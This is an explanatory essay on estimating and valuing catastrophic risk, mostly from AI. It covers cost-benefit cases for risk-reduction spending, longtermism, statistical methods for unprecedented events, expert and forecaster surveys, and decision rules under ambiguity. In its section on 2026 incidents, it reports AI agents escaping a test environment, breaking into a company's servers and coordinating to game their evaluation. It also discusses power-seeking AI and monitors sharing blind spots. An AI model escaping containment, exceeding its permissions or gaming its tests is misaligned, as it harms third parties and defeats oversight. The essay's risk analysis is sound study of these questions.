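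These costs add up to about $320 billion, and the paper allows $400 billion. It then assumes that the package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which means 181,500 fewer expected deaths among 330 million people. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. The paper discounts this at 7% as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion, or 1.6 times the $400 billion cost.

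About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the package would be worth $517 billion even if we counted only the benefits to them. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. Under a much stricter standard of $100,000 per QALY, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs.

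The package would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years, which is too little for diminishing returns to income or interactions between catastrophes to change the answer much. The calculation also leaves out most of the people the package would protect. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would prevent at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, at a cost of $80,000 each, compared with $2.2 million each if only American deaths are counted.

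The 17% does not enter the benefit calculation, which depends on the assumed cut of 0.1 points. The estimates of total risk only make that cut look modest, at about a twentieth of the risk for the decade. To support the assumption, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but the claim is an intuition about the combined effect of dozens of measures, and they concede that experts disagree about what the nuclear ones would do. On their cautious assumptions, the break-even cut is 0.062 points, so the package would fail the cost-benefit test if its true effect were more than about 38% smaller than they assume. With the higher VSL and the 3% rate, the break-even cut falls to 0.025 points.

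AI makes up more than half of Ord's estimate of total risk but only about 3% of the spending. The $10 billion for AI would break even by itself if it cut the decade's risk by 15 in a million. That is a very low threshold, but the chapter gives no separate estimate of what the money would achieve.

The pandemic measures have a much firmer basis. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than those measures cost. This recorded base rate could justify over nine-tenths of the package, but justifying the AI spending would require a forecast of an unprecedented event.

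Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the cost of delay, but their numbers allow a rough calculation. Suppose the 0.1-point reduction in risk is spread evenly over the decade, and a two-year delay loses the first two years of protection while the bill stays at $400 billion. At $7 million a life and a 7% discount rate, the lost protection is worth about $230 billion and postponing the bill saves about $51 billion, so the delay costs roughly $180 billion. If the entire risk fell at the end of the decade and late work were just as effective, the delay would lose no protection and would save the $51 billion.

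### People not yet born

So far these calculations have counted mainly people who are alive now. Counting everyone whose birth extinction would prevent changes the answer enormously.

With Stern's background hazard of 0.1% a year, the country of 10 million people has about 10 billion expected life-years ahead of it, so a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of immediate extinction saves 10,000 expected life-years. At the $611,000 per life-year that the US health department's VSL implies, and with no discounting, the cut is worth $6.1 billion, or $611 per person. People who consider only their own survival would pay $10 each for it. Counting future life-years in the same way, a one-in-a-thousand cut would be worth $611,000 per person, far more than people could pay.

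Shulman and Thornley describe a 2007 paper on human extinction in which Jason Matheny counted future lives and compared the cost per life-year with the thresholds that governments use for ordinary health spending. They object that a government that funded everything that passed this test would spend more than most of its citizens would accept. They credit Richard Posner, an American judge, with applying cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes earlier, in a 2004 book, and with recognising that placing a very large value on future generations could justify extreme sacrifices now.

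They call this problem overshooting, and it is their main objection to a well-known argument for longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well deserves particular concern. The argument holds that the future population could be enormous, that its lives would probably be good, and that more good lives are better. A government that acted on it might build sealed underground colonies, pay researchers to avoid risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. Many people also reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

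Shulman and Thornley instead base the value on the lives of people alive today. They claim that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight. The best measures, such as AI safety research and pathogen monitoring, are justified under either approach, and further measures reduce the risk by less and less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance reduces the total by half a percentage point. Halving the other as well reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

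This claim is plausible for research and monitoring, but they offer no estimate of how much risk would remain. They also list slowing dangerous technology among the measures that only the longtermist government would fund on a large scale. If the most effective protection against AI were a costly delay in building it, the gap between the two policies could be wide.

They also recognise that refuges designed to help a few survivors rebuild civilisation would fail a test based on present lives, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. They therefore propose including what citizens would pay for the sake of their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Attitudes seem open to persuasion. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction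 rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

Ord, whose risk estimates they use, disputes that longtermism demands too much sacrifice. He argues that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without implying unlimited sacrifice. Someone might feel, for instance, that it would be terrible to be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 generations. Even a person who gives future people equal weight can hold that a government may force its citizens to give up only so much, just as someone can value foreigners' lives equally without wanting to spend the whole national budget on them. His own proposal is moderate. He would raise world spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from under a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

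Shulman and Thornley reply that they meant only the argument from the enormous number of future lives. They accept that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but say a government can't use those arguments to work out how much risk a measure must remove per $1 billion to be worth funding. Their $400 billion covers ten years, so it comes to only about 0.14% of US GDP a year, roughly a seventh of Ord's 1% target. Ord, who put the $400 billion at about 2% of one year's GDP, thought it was close to his target.

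Ord is right that caring about future people does not commit anyone to ruinous spending. But he does not derive his spending limits from the valuation itself, and a 1% budget cannot be used to determine which measures deserve the money or how much a year's delay costs. Willingness to pay does give a figure for the cost of delay, but it counts future people only as much as present citizens happen to care about them.

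## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

The calculations so far used an assumed hazard rate, such as 1% a year for the country of 10 million. A record with no catastrophes puts a loose upper limit on that rate.

Suppose ten years have passed without the event, and the yearly risk was the same unknown p throughout. The chance of ten clean years is (1 − p)^10. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives this test satisfies:

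(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

A yearly risk as high as 26% is therefore compatible with the record. For longer records, 3 divided by the number of years without the event closely approximates the upper bound.

A cost-of-delay calculation needs a best estimate of the event's annual probability, p, as well as an upper limit. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule provides the estimate. It starts by treating every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After ten years without the event, each value gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)^10, or 11(1 − p)^10 once the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The average p under these weights is 1/12, or 8.3%. In general, the estimate after n years without the event is 1/(n + 2).

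With no record at all, Laplace's rule gives any new technology a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the rule gives 8.3% for the next year, while the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives 4.5%. The data are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the starting assumptions.

More years without the event would lower the 95% upper bound on the hazard rate, but far too slowly to help. In the earlier example, a $5 billion safety programme that cuts the hazard by 40% breaks even at a hazard rate of about 4.4 in a million a year. It would take nearly 700,000 years without the event to bring the bound below that rate.

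### When the technology changes or nobody survives

Both estimates assume a constant risk. If the hazard instead doubles every year, next year's hazard is almost exactly equal to the sum of the past ten years' hazards, just as 1,024 is one more than 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512. Ten years without an event rule out a sum that would have made such a run less than 5% likely, so they rule out only a risk above 95% for next year.

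AI is much closer to this case than to the constant one. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's servers on their own initiative, which the systems of 2016 could not have done. The years before such agents existed therefore provide little evidence about the risks they pose.

A long record is more useful for hazards that stay the same. Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, so the 95% upper bound on the annual probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids is about 1 in 67,000. Stern's 0.1% a year is about 67 times higher, so it makes sense only as an estimate of dangers that people have created recently.

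Even that bound has a problem, because only survivors can examine the record. Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 each have a 0.1% risk. After ten years, about one of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safer ones will still have inhabitants, all of whom will find no extinction in their planet's record. Some people conclude that a clean record is no evidence of safety, since any observer was bound to find one.

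That seems too strong. Nearly all the survivors live on safe planets, so someone who doesn't know which kind they live on should conclude that theirs is probably safe. But humanity has only one planet to observe, and philosophers dispute whether it can reason as if it had been selected at random from many survivors. The problem nearly disappears for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most people would live to record it.

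### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers can often estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened from records of the smaller failures that would lead to it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree traces a safety system's failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The analyst assigns a measured rate to each failure or error and combines the rates to estimate the probability of the whole accident.

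Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Either of two pumps can then cool the reactor, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the accident happens once in 10 million years. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood, both fail about 1 time in 900, and the accident is about 11 times more likely.

The best-known application is the Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced for the US government in 1975. No large commercial reactor in the country had melted down by then. The team used trees for two plants to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether the estimate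 was too high or too low.

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. American reactors had run for roughly 430 reactor-years over the previous decade. At the study's rate, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. Still, the study had correctly identified small leaks and operator errors as more important than the large pipe breaks that engineers had feared most.

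The worldwide record is worse. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at a rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years there should have been about one. Five cores have melted in the three best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the study covered two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. But at Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors at once, which is the pump problem on a larger scale.

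For AI, nobody has failure rates to put into the tree. Shared causes of failure would also be hard to rule out. If a developer uses one model to monitor another and trained both on similar data, the two models may well have the same blind spots.

### Near misses

A near miss replaces part of the tree with an observation. The estimate is then:

yearly risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

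In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and the operators shut off the emergency cooling, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and its operators caught the mistake in time. The industry did not pass on the lesson effectively.

After Three Mile Island, engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory searched reports of mishaps from 1969 to 1979 for such precursors and estimated how close each had come to a meltdown. Their 1982 study put the meltdown rate at between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 reactor-years, at least 34 times the Rasmussen estimate. If that rate had continued, American reactors would have had at least seven more meltdowns by now, but they have had none. Plants became safer after 1979, partly because of such studies, so we can't tell from the record whether the estimate was too high or the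 safety improvements prevented meltdowns.

People can also mistake a near miss for evidence of safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged booster rocket seals on several shuttle flights. Managers took each safe return as a sign that the seals could tolerate the damage.

Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 has a 0.02% to 0.5% chance each year of occurring and growing into a war between the United States and Russia. Hellman counted one such crisis in about 50 years, or 2% a year. He then gave a 10% to 50% chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10% to 50% chance that this use escalates to full-scale war. Those two judgements account for the whole width of his range, which becomes 2% to 39% over a century.

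### Extrapolation from smaller events

Some dangers range from small to large, and the small ones happen often enough to count. Earthquakes are the standard example. Each one-point increase in magnitude makes them roughly ten times rarer, and the world has about one a year of magnitude 8 or more. Extrapolating from this gives one of magnitude 9 or more every ten years, or about 12 since 1900, but only five have occurred.

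So the method is accurate to within a factor of three when extended one magnitude beyond the plentiful data. Extending it another magnitude would predict a magnitude 10 earthquake every century, but no known fault is long enough to produce one. Estimates can also be too low. Official forecasters expected nothing much above magnitude 8 for the coast near Fukushima, but in 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami into the nuclear plant there.

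Extrapolating from small earthquakes to large ones works because both have the same mechanism. A software error that costs a firm a day's business and an AI system that takes control of a country may have little in common, even if both are classed as AI incidents. Extrapolation also requires measuring events on the same scale. If that scale is deaths, incidents in which nobody dies provide no starting point for the curve.

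### Multiplying conditional steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a longer chain for AI. In his 2021 version, each step assumes that the ones before it have happened:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and that outperform people in important fields: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. Systems that would seek power against their makers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to use: 40%.
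4. Some systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion in damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Reviewers who used the same framework reached totals from far below 0.01% to over 75%, according to the online explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

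Because the estimates are multiplied together, small disagreements about them can change the result a lot. Lowering each of the first five estimates by ten percentage points cuts the final probability to 1.8%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 12%. Few people could say whether they would put step 3 at 30%, 40% or 50%.

Critics also object that a long chain biases the answer downwards. If the early steps have happened, the world has turned out to be dangerous, and people tend not to raise their probabilities for the later steps enough to reflect that. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. But a series of plausible steps can also make disaster sound more likely than it is. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord gets his 10% for the next century by multiplying only two numbers, a 50% chance of human-level AI and a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe.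 This avoids most of the multiplication but leaves nearly all the difficulty in estimating the 20%.

Decomposing the estimate at least helps show where people disagree. Two people who estimate the probability at 1% and 12% may find that they agree about the technology and differ only about whether humans would regain control, a question that evidence might eventually settle.

### What AI researchers answer

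The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that has run them since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, which the project ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied.

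The survey asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

The low response rate could have biased the results. If everyone who ignored the invitation thinks the risk is negligible, only about 4% of those invited would put it at 10% or more. That is very unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule out a less extreme bias. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues the sample came from.

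A sample can also lean heavily the other way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range. People who attend a talk on AI extinction are a self-selected group, as the paper acknowledges.

Wording had little effect on most of the risk answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only one of the four versions in the 2023 survey that Jones used produced the higher median of 10%. That version asked only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. These outcomes are a subset of all extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, so they can't be more likely than the total. Different respondents answered each version, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but the medians can't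 both be right.

Questions about dates show a much larger effect. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain by respondents considering law and custom as well as ability, though some may have done so.

The way a survey asks about risk can also leave a very different impression of the field. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question, as Portfolio notes. This doesn't conflict with surveys that ask for a probability, because a person can worry most about disinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

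Asking more respondents does not always add evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was also 10%. The models presumably learned from text that discusses these surveys, so the match is weak confirmation at best.

### Probabilities without dates

The main AI Impacts question has no deadline, but the expected loss from delaying safety work depends on the period over which the risk is spread. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is a hazard rate of about 1% a year. If the same risk is spread over a century, the rate is about 0.1% a year, and the expected loss from a two-year delay is about a tenth as large.

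Public statements are often unclear about the period a probability covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in its text, but the summary at the top gives the period as "this decade", which had only about four years left. The change more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

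Other researchers' estimates come with different time frames and conditions. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts extinction at about 50% with no stated date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates that range from under 0.01% to 99.9%, from the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy respectively, but the list mixes definitions of the outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, called 10% within a decade not unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

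### Panels of experts and forecasters

Structured methods are designed to improve on raw opinion. In a Delphi study, experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their ratings over several rounds. MIT researchers ran one on AI with 272 experts in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the panel gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI that develops dangerous capabilities.

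*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the surveys do, so its numbers, which look alarming next to theirs, are not directly comparable. It counts any event that causes more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. At $10 million a life, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. The panel was also partly self-selected. The study reports that 163 participants came through direct invitations and nominations by colleagues, so the other 109 must have come through a public sign-up form or outreach in professional networks.

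Forecasting tournaments add people with a record of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions better, compares AI experts with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well on earlier questions. Its standing panel answers new questions in waves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one on a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives these medians from late spring 2026:

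| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Because these forecasts have dates, they imply annual hazard rates, which for the experts are about 0.07% until 2030, 0.09% from then until 2050, and 0.06% after that. These estimates are rough because the median at each date may come from a different person. Still, the rate is almost constant, which is surprising because most of the experts expect the technology to become far more powerful.

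The forecasts give a first estimate of how many deaths delay would add in the country of 10 million. If a safety programme would cut the risk by 40% (again an invented figure), waiting two years at the 2030 rates adds at least 530 expected deaths using the experts' median forecast and 180 using the superforecasters'. The two-year delay in fitting soot filters added 800.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

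The gap was wider in FRI's first large tournament on existential risk, which ran from June to October 2022 (FRI, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The median AI expert in that tournament gave a 12% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, against about 2% for superforecasters (*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*). The two projects had different participants, so the narrowing doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

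Selection probably explains some of the gap between AI risk experts' and superforecasters' estimates. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers and to accept invitations to forecast them. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where starting from past frequencies works well. The past frequency of an unprecedented event is zero, and starting there may be a mistake.

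In 2026, superforecasters still put the risk by 2100 at half the experts' level, and lower expectations of AI progress explain that gap poorly. Superforecasters did expect slower progress in 2022, when their median date for an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, against 2030 for the experts. It happened in 2025. By 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts on one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

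The remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do. To find its source, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much. They also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer, but one of the best was expected to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. When the question covered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, however, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, which matters when deciding when to start spending.

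Each expert's forecast is also uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to experts' own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. Choosing the right expert would therefore remove only part of the variation.

Readers can also mistake what a panel predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts what share of panelists would later say that AI progress matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected it after a critic objected. A forecast that 23% of panelists will say the scenario happened is compatible with almost any probability that it will happen.

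### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, takes these numbers from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr.

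In these events, agents reached real systems without permission, so analysts can now start counting how often this kind of failure happens. The 700 agents count as one event because they acted together. If one such event happens in a year, the 95% range for the underlying yearly rate is 0.03 to 5.6, which is wide but far better than any estimate available for extinction. To compare years, analysts would also need to know how many tests developers ran and how many incidents they did not disclose or never noticed.

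The near-miss formula then requires the chance that such an incident becomes a catastrophe, which can't be estimated from past cases because there are none. With five incidents a year, a chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a yearly risk of 0.5%, and a chance of 1 in a million gives 0.0005%. At Davis-Besse, engineers could list the remaining safety systems that could keep the stuck valve from leading to a meltdown, and they had failure rates for many of them. Nobody has such a list for the steps between agents breaking into a company and killing a large part of humanity. The agents would need the means and a motive, and people would have to fail to stop them.

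The incidents bear on parts of Carlsmith's chain by making it harder to believe that AI systems will stay within their limits merely because their developers intend them to. They are weaker evidence on his fourth step, which requires a trillion dollars of damage, and weaker still on whether people would lose control permanently.

How far these break-ins should move an overall estimate depends on how surprising they were. If someone put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and thought such a break-in twice as likely in a world heading for one, Bayes' rule would raise the estimate to 9.5%. Someone who expected break-ins either way learns nothing from them about catastrophe, which may be why people who already disagreed still disagreed after seeing the same incident. A visible failure can also reduce later risk if developers respond to it, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island.

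The main surveys came too early to show how experts weighed this evidence. Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, and the FRI panel gave its forecasts before July. More recently, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is small, and "very plausible" could mean 5% to one researcher and 60% to another.

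## Deciding when no probability is agreed

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A government has to set its budget without waiting for them to agree, but it can use break-even analysis to work out how much a programme would have to cut the risk to be worth its price.

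Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and protects 340 million people, about the population of the United States. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. Dividing the cost by this total shows that the programme is worth its cost if it cuts the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all by about 2.9 in a million. That cut would prevent 1,000 deaths on average, the same number that $10 billion spent on road safety would have to prevent at $10 million a life. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of the population, the required cut is ten times larger, 29 in a million.

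The two groups may then agree on the programme without agreeing on the risk. The sceptics should support it if it removes at least one part in 400 of the risk they estimate, and the concerned group should support it if it removes at least one part in 68,000 of theirs. These thresholds assume no discounting and that an existential catastrophe kills everyone.

### How regulators use break-even analysis

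The White House budget office tells agencies to run this kind of test when they cannot put a price on important benefits, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). Counter-terrorism analysts often solve instead for how likely an attack would have to be for a security measure's benefits to equal its cost. RAND, a research institute, applied the method to a US rule on travel at land borders, using a probabilistic model of terrorist attacks to estimate the losses. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the budget office leaves nearly all homeland security rules out of its yearly totals of regulatory benefits because it regards estimates of future attacks as conjecture.

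A measure can fail the break-even test. In a sample case from the IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis*, officials reject a policy because they doubt it could make attacks a hundred times less likely, as it would have to do to justify its cost. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* reaches a similar conclusion about American security spending as a whole, which rose by a total of more than $1 trillion, or about $100 billion a year, in the decade after the attacks of September 2001. If a typical attack does $1 billion of damage, the extra spending would have to prevent 100 attacks a year. Most people can see that this is implausible, because they know roughly how many attacks there have been.

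Nobody has a comparable sense of whether $10 billion of AI safety research would cut the risk of extinction by 3 in a million. The main objection to break-even analysis is that it replaces a guess about the size of the risk with a guess about the effect of the spending. The National Academies note that the method does not establish the link between a rule and its benefits. With so many lives at stake, the required effect is so small that almost any proposal labeled "AI safety" would pass if officials gave it the benefit of the doubt.

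A programme could also increase the risk, because some safety research makes AI systems more useful and so may bring forward the systems it is meant to protect against. If a programme is equally likely to cut the risk by 10 in a million or raise it by 8 in a million, its average effect is a cut of 1 in a million, and it fails the break-even test. Break-even analysis works best when every plausible estimate of the effect is on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise, the government needs some rule for choosing between the estimates.

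### Four rules for choosing under ambiguity

Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probability is right, and many people dislike it more than ordinary risk. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both preferences.

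In the earlier example of a country of 10 million, the lives of the whole population are valued at $100 trillion. Experts disagree about whether the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the next two years is zero, 1 in 10,000 or 4 in 10,000. A safety programme that starts now would cut that risk by 40%. Starting in two years instead would save $8 billion, because better tools will be available by then. From that point on, the country would be in the same position either way. The government could also start half the programme now, for half the extra cost and half the reduction in risk.

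The table gives the extra cost plus the expected loss of life over the two years, in billions of dollars. At the highest risk, for example, the expected loss is $40 billion. Starting now cuts it to $24 billion and costs $8 billion, for a total of $32 billion.

| Choice | No risk | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | Average | Largest regret | Average plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 8 | 14 | 32 | 18.0 | 8 | 20.4 |
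| Start half now | 4 | 12 | 36 | 17.3 | 4 | 20.5 |
| Wait two years | 0 | 10 | 40 | 16.7 | 8 | 20.7 |

A government that takes a simple average of the three estimates waits. One that prepares for the worst considers only the highest risk and starts now, because starting now has the smallest loss in that column, $32 billion.

Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost at the same risk. Starting the whole programme now causes $8 billion of regret if there is no risk, and waiting causes $8 billion if the risk is 4 in 10,000. Starting half the programme never causes more than $4 billion, so a government that minimises its largest regret starts half.

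The last column penalises ambiguity by adding a tenth of the gap between a choice's best and worst results to its average. With this penalty the government starts now, but it would wait if the penalty were less than a twelfth of the gap.

How much these disagreements matter depends on what an early start costs. For an all-or-nothing choice, the most that each rule would justify paying to start two years early is:

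| Rule | Highest extra cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| Average the estimates | $6.7 billion |
| Minimise the largest regret | $8 billion |
| Average plus a penalty of a tenth of the gap | $8.3 billion |
| Prepare for the worst | $16 billion |

The choice among the four rules affects the decision only if starting early costs between $6.7 billion and $16 billion more than waiting. The government would start now under all four rules if the extra cost were lower, and wait under all four if it were higher. If waiting saved only the interest on a $5 billion programme, the extra cost of starting early would be about $0.3 billion, so the government would start now.

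Like the other rules, preparing for the worst has a drawback, which is that it ignores how many experts believe in the worst case. If 99 of 100 experts said there was no risk, the government would still pay up to $16 billion because of the remaining expert's estimate. If that expert raised the estimate to 1%, the government would pay up to $400 billion.

Regret depends on which other options exist. Suppose the government could also halt the dangerous activity for two years, which would remove the risk and cost $20 billion. Halting would cause $20 billion of regret if there was no risk, so a government that minimises regret would not choose it, but having the option still changes its decision. At the highest risk, the best available result is now $20 billion instead of $32 billion. The largest regret therefore rises to $16 billion for starting half the programme and $12 billion for starting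 now, so the government switches to starting the whole programme now. A government that prepared for the worst would choose the halt.

Averaging requires weights, which experts may also dispute, and high estimates dominate the result. If the concerned group in the AI study gets only a tenth of the weight, the average risk is 2.1%, nearly 18 times the sceptics' figure. Still, averaging seems the best default, because it is the only one of the four rules that always weighs each estimate by its credibility. The worst case is more useful as a check on whether the government has left something out.

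### When the average has no limit

Averaging works only if the average is finite. In *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the average may not be finite for some catastrophes. He restated the argument with less mathematics in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011).

The argument concerns how quickly probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, they shrink at least exponentially. In a fat-tailed one they shrink much more slowly. Weitzman compares one of each for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide:

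| Warming of at least | 3°C | 4.5°C | 6°C | 8°C | 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail | 50% | 15% | 6% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Thin tail | 50% | 15% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.00007% |

The two distributions are similar for moderate warming, where most of the evidence lies, but differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C. Extreme events are rare, so past data provide little evidence of how often they occur. Someone who is unsure which distribution is right has to average over several, which tends to make the tail fatter.

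As damage from warming makes people poorer, each remaining dollar becomes more valuable. If the value of a dollar rises faster than the probabilities of worse outcomes shrink, the expected benefit of preventing warming is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should give up nearly all its output to avoid even a small part of the risk.

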